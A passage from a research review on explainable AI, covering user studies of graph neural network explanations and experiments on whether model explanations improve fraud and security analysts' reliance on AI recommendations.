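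Ten people each rated ten subgraphs that explained predictions about papers in the Cora citation network. For every subgraph, they saw the model's probabilities on the full graph, on the subgraph and on two versions with edges removed. They scored from 1 to 5 how well the subgraph reproduced the prediction, how important each removed part seemed and how much they accepted the result.

Participants accepted subgraphs that reproduced the prediction much more readily than ones that didn't. They were also more convinced that a part caused the prediction when removing it had a larger effect. So their opinions followed the model's behaviour, but the display included charts of the probabilities, which they could compare directly. Without those charts, they would have had to judge the subgraph by its appearance. This suggests that software should show the model's output on the subgraph next to the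 subgraph itself, at least for users who can read such charts.

Cedro and Martens (2024), in *GraphXAIN*, used a language model to turn GNNExplainer's subgraph and list of important features into a short story. They asked 20 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to rate their agreement with eight statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The stories scored significantly higher than GNNExplainer's own output for being understandable (4.3 compared with 3.3), satisfying, convincing and suitable for communicating predictions to others. The differences on the other four statements, including one about trust, were not significant. The story and GNNExplainer's output shown together scored higher than GNNExplainer's output alone on all eight statements.

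The problem is that the extra persuasiveness comes from the language model's general knowledge. In one example, the GNN predicts that a basketball player has a high salary, and GNNExplainer lists the number of games he played as an important feature. The story adds that appearing in more games often signals competence and reliability. The language model receives the feature values, importance scores, subgraph and prediction, but nothing about how the GNN combines them, so it has to supply this reason itself.

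Another story explains a high predicted rating for the film *8½*, which it once misnames "5½". It treats the film's low box-office revenue as a possible sign of artistic value, but a fluent writer could just as easily have explained high revenue as a sign of popularity.

Cedro and Martens acknowledge that language models may invent details and that the stories need quantitative tests. One simple test would be to shuffle GNNExplainer's importance scores before generating the stories. If people found stories based on shuffled scores equally convincing, their ratings would reflect the quality of the writing rather than information about the GNN.

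In *GNNXEMPLAR*, Armgaan, Jain and colleagues (2025) compared text with subgraphs as ways to explain how a GNN recognizes a whole class of nodes. Their method picks representative nodes and uses a language model to write rules for the nodes that resemble them. Sixty people with some knowledge of machine learning each chose between a text rule and a subgraph in five comparisons. They chose the text 200 times out of 300, and 45 of the 60 chose it more often than the subgraph. The preference was weakest, at 36 to 24, in a comparison where the researchers had deliberately picked a small, simple subgraph.

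Armgaan and colleagues told survey participants that there were no right or wrong answers, so the survey measured only preference. They separately measured how often the rules agree with the GNN, and found agreement on 78% to 93% of test nodes across eight datasets. But participants didn't always see the full rules, because the researchers left node features out of the survey's text to make the comparison with subgraphs fair. Two of the datasets had node features, and these supplied three of the five questions. On those questions, people may have preferred text that matched the GNN less well than the full rules.

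One of the full rules shows what a test of performance could look like. In a network of users on a question-and-answer site, the rule associated inactive users with other inactive users, although they are mostly linked to active ones. Armgaan and colleagues found that the GNN had wrongly labelled those active neighbours as inactive too, so the rule that looked wrong had captured the model's mistake.

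*InteractiveGNNExplainer* (2025) describes a similar diagnosis. A GNN had classified a theory paper in Cora as being about neural networks. From the explanation, the tool's developers suspected that the paper's misclassified neighbours were responsible, and cutting the link to one of them corrected the prediction. In both cases, the developers used their own tool to find the fault. An experiment could give the same cases to people who had not built the tool, with and without the explanation, and count how many find the cause.

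## Whether explanations improve analysts' reliance on a model

Analysts at a bank or a security company decide whether to block a payment or investigate an alarm, and a model's score is part of their evidence. An explanation is useful to them if it leads to better decisions than the score alone.

### More agreement is not better reliance

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) defines reliance as following an AI's recommendation, and over-reliance as following it when it is wrong. It calls reliance appropriate when people can tell whether a recommendation is correct and accept or override it accordingly.

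Suppose an analyst reviews 100 alerts and the model is right about 80 of them. Each decision is a yes or a no, so overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer. The table compares three imaginary displays:

| Display | Follows the model when it is right (of 80) | Follows the model when it is wrong (of 20) | Total agreement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 70 | 8 | 78 | 82 |
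| Score with a persuasive explanation | 74 | 16 | 90 | 78 |
| Score with an explanation that exposes errors | 74 | 4 | 78 | 90 |

The persuasive explanation raises agreement from 78 to 90 but lowers the number of correct decisions from 82 to 78, below the 80 the analyst would get by always following the model. The explanation that exposes errors leaves agreement at 78 and raises the number of correct decisions from 82 to 90. A bank that tracked only how often its analysts agreed with the model would choose the persuasive explanation, which produces the fewest correct decisions of the three displays.

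Agreement also overstates reliance, because an analyst may agree with the model without being influenced by it. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares people's judgments before and after they receive the advice. A good switch is a change from a wrong answer to a right one, and a bad switch is the reverse.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) judges an explanation by how well the person and the AI perform together, and recommends a control group that gets no explanation. Without that group, researchers can't tell whether an improvement came from the explanation or from the AI's prediction.

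### Explanations that increase reliance on wrong advice

If an AI is much more accurate than the people it advises, anything that makes them follow it will improve their results, even an explanation that teaches them nothing. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. One used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation, while others also saw explanations for its top answer or its top two.

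People advised by the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not measurably improve their performance further. According to *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), which reanalyses the LSAT task, explanations improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong. Explanations written by experts helped no more than the AI's own. Bansal and colleagues suggest that designers may be wrong to aim for the most convincing explanation.

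Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, describe the same pattern in earlier experiments where people and the AI were about equally good. When the AI was wrong, people did worse than they would have with no AI. As the title indicates, Vasconcelos et al. nevertheless hold that explanations can reduce over-reliance.

Changing the form of the explanation doesn't necessarily prevent overreliance. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes* cites a study in which explanations based on examples or rules also increased reliance on incorrect recommendations. It suggests that people may take an explanation as a general sign of competence and stop checking the advice.

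Matschak and colleagues looked for the psychological cause. They asked 200 people online to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000, with advice from an AI. About half also saw a SHAP explanation, which uses Shapley values to show how much each feature, such as the car's age, contributed to the AI's recommendation. The original model was 98% accurate, but the researchers altered its inputs so that half of its recommendations were wrong. Participants never learned how well they were doing.

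On average, each person made 0.6 good switches and 1.0 bad ones, so the advice lowered their score by about 0.4 correct answers out of twelve. People who found the AI more transparent made slightly more switches of both kinds. A statistical model split the relationship between transparency and bad switches into two opposing parts. With trust in the AI and the responsibility assigned to it held constant, people who found it more transparent made fewer bad switches (a standardized effect of −0.26). But they also tended to consider it more competent and hold it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more bad switches (+0.43 together).

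This account is plausible, but the experiment is weaker evidence that explanations cause bad decisions than its summary suggests. The correlation between receiving an explanation and making bad switches was only 0.105, or about 0.3 extra bad switches per person, which could easily arise by chance. Participants also rated the AI after finishing the tasks, so some may have rated it highly because they had followed it often. The AI in the experiment was wrong half the time, and few organizations would knowingly deploy such a model.

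### When the explanation itself is wrong

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) summarizes two experiments in which researchers deliberately gave people incorrect explanations. Morrison and colleagues asked people to identify birds with an AI's help, and explanations that didn't match the picture lowered their accuracy, particularly among non-experts. Spitzer and colleagues found that incorrect written explanations of architectural styles made people less accurate at classifying buildings, both with the AI's help and afterwards on their own. A similar effect in a bank could do lasting damage, since junior analysts partly learn what fraud looks like from the alerts they handle.

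These experiments measured the accuracy of people's decisions, not their understanding of the model. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* points out that the effects could therefore come from changes in trust.

They also tested explanations that were wrong about the birds or buildings, which is different from being unfaithful to the model. In the running example, an analyst would see nothing on the screen to contradict an explanation that marks the link to C. Conversely, if a fraud detector flags an account only because of its branch, a faithful explanation will look wrong and give the analyst a good reason to dismiss the alert.

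*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* cites a study of image classification that found no relationship between explanations' scores on automatic tests and the quality of people's decisions. The study's participants often succeeded even when the explanation highlighted the wrong region, probably because they could recognize the object themselves. Faithfulness may therefore still help where people depend more on the explanation.

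Bansal and colleagues mention a case in which an explanation helped experts find a fault. A model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk. It was a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each feature, so doctors could read the effect of asthma directly and suspected a spurious correlation. This explanation described the model's behaviour for all patients, whereas a subgraph or saliency map usually accompanies one decision and can make even a wrong decision look reasonable.

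### Three fraud analysts, two experiments

The best evidence about professionals comes from two experiments with the same three fraud analysts at a large online retailer. The retailer's model is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. The system automatically approves transactions with low risk scores and declines those with high scores. Analysts review the cases in between.

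Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, ran the first experiment in three stages. Analysts saw only the transaction's details in the first stage, the details and the model's score in the second, and an explanation as well in the third. Each explanation listed the six features, out of 111, that contributed most to the score, with those that raised the risk in red and those that lowered it in green. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter. LIME fits a simple model to the random forest's outputs on altered copies of the data, and TreeInterpreter is made for tree models. Half of the transactions were fraudulent.

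| Information shown | Transactions | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments blocked | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

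The analysts were most accurate without the model. Seeing its score made them faster but reduced their accuracy to about the level of guessing. That drop (p = 0.08) was significant only at the lenient 10% threshold that Jesus and colleagues used. Adding explanations recovered part of the lost accuracy, but none differed significantly from the score alone. The experiment therefore gives at most weak evidence that explanations help.

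The share of fraud in the sample also affects which display gives the highest accuracy. In normal work, about 15% of the transactions these analysts review are fraudulent. At that rate, if they had caught the same share of fraud and blocked the same share of legitimate payments as they did in the sample, their accuracy would have been 72% with the score, 77% with the data only, and slightly higher, at 78% to 80%, with the explanations. But an analyst who approved everything would have been right 85% of the time while catching no fraud, so accuracy is a poor measure of success here.

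The second experiment in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) made the task more like the analysts' real work. The researchers kept the actual fraud rate of 15%, used 500 new transactions in each condition, and let the analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they normally can. They also added one control that showed randomly chosen features as the explanation and another that showed irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.

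Their main measure was the share of possible revenue that analysts lost through mistakes. In their calculation, approving a fraudulent payment costs three times its value, because of fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. Blocking a legitimate payment costs 0.8 times its value, because the customer may pay another way or never come back. Missing a fraud therefore costs nearly four times as much as blocking a legitimate payment of the same size.

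| Information shown | Revenue lost | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments blocked | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 51.3 |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 57.7 |
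| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 62.2 |

Jesus and colleagues had also used TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree models. Analysts were most accurate when they saw LIME's explanations, but they also lost the most revenue, because they blocked few legitimate payments and missed a lot of fraud.

Compared with showing the score alone, none of the explanations significantly changed revenue lost, accuracy or the share of cases passed to a senior analyst. Two made the analysts significantly slower, TreeSHAP by about 16 seconds per decision and TreeInterpreter by about 14. Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that the explanations made matters slightly worse, since the retailer values speed.

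The score did help, mostly by saving time. Amarasinghe and colleagues count each case passed to a senior analyst as ten extra minutes, and the share of such cases fell from 5.9% to 2.2% when analysts could see the score. This accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per decision. The score also raised accuracy, although it had lowered accuracy in the first experiment. The experiments' different fraud rates don't explain this reversal, because the score would still have lowered accuracy in the first experiment at a fraud rate of 15%.

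Explanations made the analysts more confident but did not measurably improve their decisions. The share of decisions they marked "I'm sure" was more than ten percentage points higher than with the score alone. Towers and colleagues similarly found confident wrong answers about Ms. Pacman agents. When shown random and irrelevant features, the analysts were less confident and rated the information much lower, so they could tell sensible explanations from senseless ones.

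The experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit or harm. Each condition contained only about 75 fraudulent transactions, so the drop in fraud caught, from 49.3% with the score to 38.4% with TreeSHAP, is about eight transactions. The conditions also came in a fixed order, with TreeSHAP the first explanation and the random and irrelevant features last. By the time the analysts saw those, they may have learned to ignore explanations or been tired. They also got no feedback on their decisions during the experiment, though they said afterwards that feedback is an important part of their normal work.

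All the transactions the analysts reviewed scored between 500 and 617 on a scale of 0 to 1,000, except a few that other rules had flagged. These are the cases where the model's predictions are least certain. A faithful explanation of such a score may only show that the evidence is mixed, which the analyst could already infer from the score.

Even so, this study provides better evidence than many because it includes a comparison with the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues contrast it with a 2018 study by Lundberg and colleagues, in which five anaesthetists tried to predict when patients would run short of oxygen during surgery. The doctors did better with both a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than with neither. No condition showed them the predictions alone, so the predictions may account for all of the improvement.

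Both fraud experiments explained a random forest that scores transactions from a table of features, and neither involved a GNN. An explanatory subgraph could be more useful than the six listed features, which mostly summarize a transaction already on the screen, because it might lead an analyst to accounts they wouldn't otherwise have opened. It could also be worse if it marks a suspicious-looking neighbour that the model ignored. A bank could test this on the mule detector with the same design, showing some alerts with the probability alone, some with a subgraph from GNNExplainer, and some with a random subgraph of the same size.

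### What security analysts say they want

Analysts in a security operations centre (SOC) monitor an organization's computer networks and triage alarms, deciding which ones point to a real attack. They are often overwhelmed by the number of alarms, and developers hope that explanations will help.

In *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 SOC analysts and interviewed 24. During triage, the analysts wanted a short summary, signs of known threats and a recommended next step. Few of them used detailed charts of feature contributions. Those who investigate incidents in depth wanted more, such as a timeline connecting several alarms or details of how the model works. Many also wanted context from their own organization, such as whether a user had ever accessed a certain resource at that hour.

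In earlier interviews, Eriksson and Grov (2022) found that SHAP and LIME can give SOC analysts useful insights by highlighting the information that mattered for an alarm.

These are opinions, not measured decisions. Worryingly, the analysts in the study by Rastogi and colleagues were willing to accept a less accurate AI if its explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence, which is how the persuasive display in the first table causes harm. Rastogi and colleagues also draw a curve on which trust rises with the amount of detail and then falls once there is too much. They based it on trust scores they assigned to interview statements, so it describes how much analysts say they would trust an AI, not whether that trust is warranted.

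How much harm over-reliance can do also depends on what analysts use an AI for. *REFINE* (2026) cites a 2025 study which found that SOC analysts use language models mainly to understand alarms, and less often to decide what to do about them. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant with a similar division of labour. In a working SOC, it gathered evidence from several systems and drafted reports, while the analysts made the final decision. They could choose whether to use it on each case and whether to rely on its output. Voluntary use is realistic, but it makes benefits harder to measure, because analysts may use the assistant more for some kinds of cases than others.

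### What security analysts do

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) measured the decisions of twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students. Each participant classified 16 simulated alarms with an AI's recommendations, four with each style of explanation: a display of the AI's confidence, a written reason of two or three sentences, a counterfactual (a statement of what would have changed the recommendation), and a hybrid that showed the confidence first and a reason on request.

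| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alarm | Self-rated workload (0 to 100) | Decisions changed after reading it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 12% |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 23% |

The hybrid and the counterfactual both did significantly better than either of the other two styles. The confidence display was the closest to a prediction without an explanation, although it also showed people how the confidence would shift if the data changed. The hybrid's lead of 17 percentage points over it is therefore some evidence that explanations can help with triage, in contrast to the fraud experiments.

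Rajhans does not report how often the AI was right, or give separate results for right and wrong recommendations. People may have done better because they followed good advice more often, rejected bad advice more often, or both. The "trust calibration" measure doesn't show which, since it is a questionnaire about how much people trust the system. Some novices accepted the written reasons uncritically, which suggests that at least one of the styles encouraged over-reliance. The study was small and simulated, and Rajhans works for a security company, so the result needs to be repeated with analysts doing their normal work.

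*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that doesn't recommend how to classify an alarm. It suggests which information to look at and uses SHAP to show evidence for and against each type of attack. Thirteen people who were not SOC analysts classified alarms with and without it. With the assistant, their accuracy improved by 21.1% and they needed 24% less time. Leaving out recommendations is an attractive way to avoid over-reliance, because people have none to follow blindly. But the participants got both the suggested information and the SHAP evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

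An explanation can improve reliance only if analysts can judge whether the reason it gives is a good one. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), a study that involved no AI, suggests that this may be difficult. Twelve full-time analysts had 30 minutes to decide whether each of six cases from their own SOC was a true or a false alarm and to write down why. They could use their normal tools and databases.

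The analysts made the right decision in 60 of the 72 answers (83%). They explained 22 of these decisions correctly, gave a wrong or too vague explanation for 35, and gave none for three. The 39% in the paper's abstract is the share of correct explanations among the 57 that analysts gave for correct decisions. Correct explanations accompanied 37% of all correct decisions and 31% of all 72 answers. The paper's case-by-case results add up to 23 correct explanations instead of 22, which would raise these three percentages by one or two points.

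Results differed widely between cases. All twelve analysts recognized a scheduled security scan as a false alarm, and eight explained it correctly, since the asset database identified the machine that ran the scan. When the alarm came from software developers' harmless traffic, eleven made the right decision but only one could say why the alarm was false. Some of the others said that the traffic simply felt normal. Neither confidence nor experience reliably predicted a good explanation, and one analyst with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasons. The three who explained best compared several parts of the logs and checked them against the asset database.

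Many analysts complained of missing information, although nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the database. Moosmann and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is finding and organizing information under time pressure. They also conclude that analysts need tools to help them understand why a decision is right, but their study did not test any such tool.

Moosmann and colleagues set a strict standard for a correct explanation. They rejected answers such as "this is suspicious", and the three graders initially agreed on 82% of the answers. Writing a good reason in five minutes is also harder than recognizing one on a screen. But an analyst who knows only that an alarm feels normal has little to compare an AI's explanation with, and would struggle to notice if it gave a plausible cause that the model did not use.
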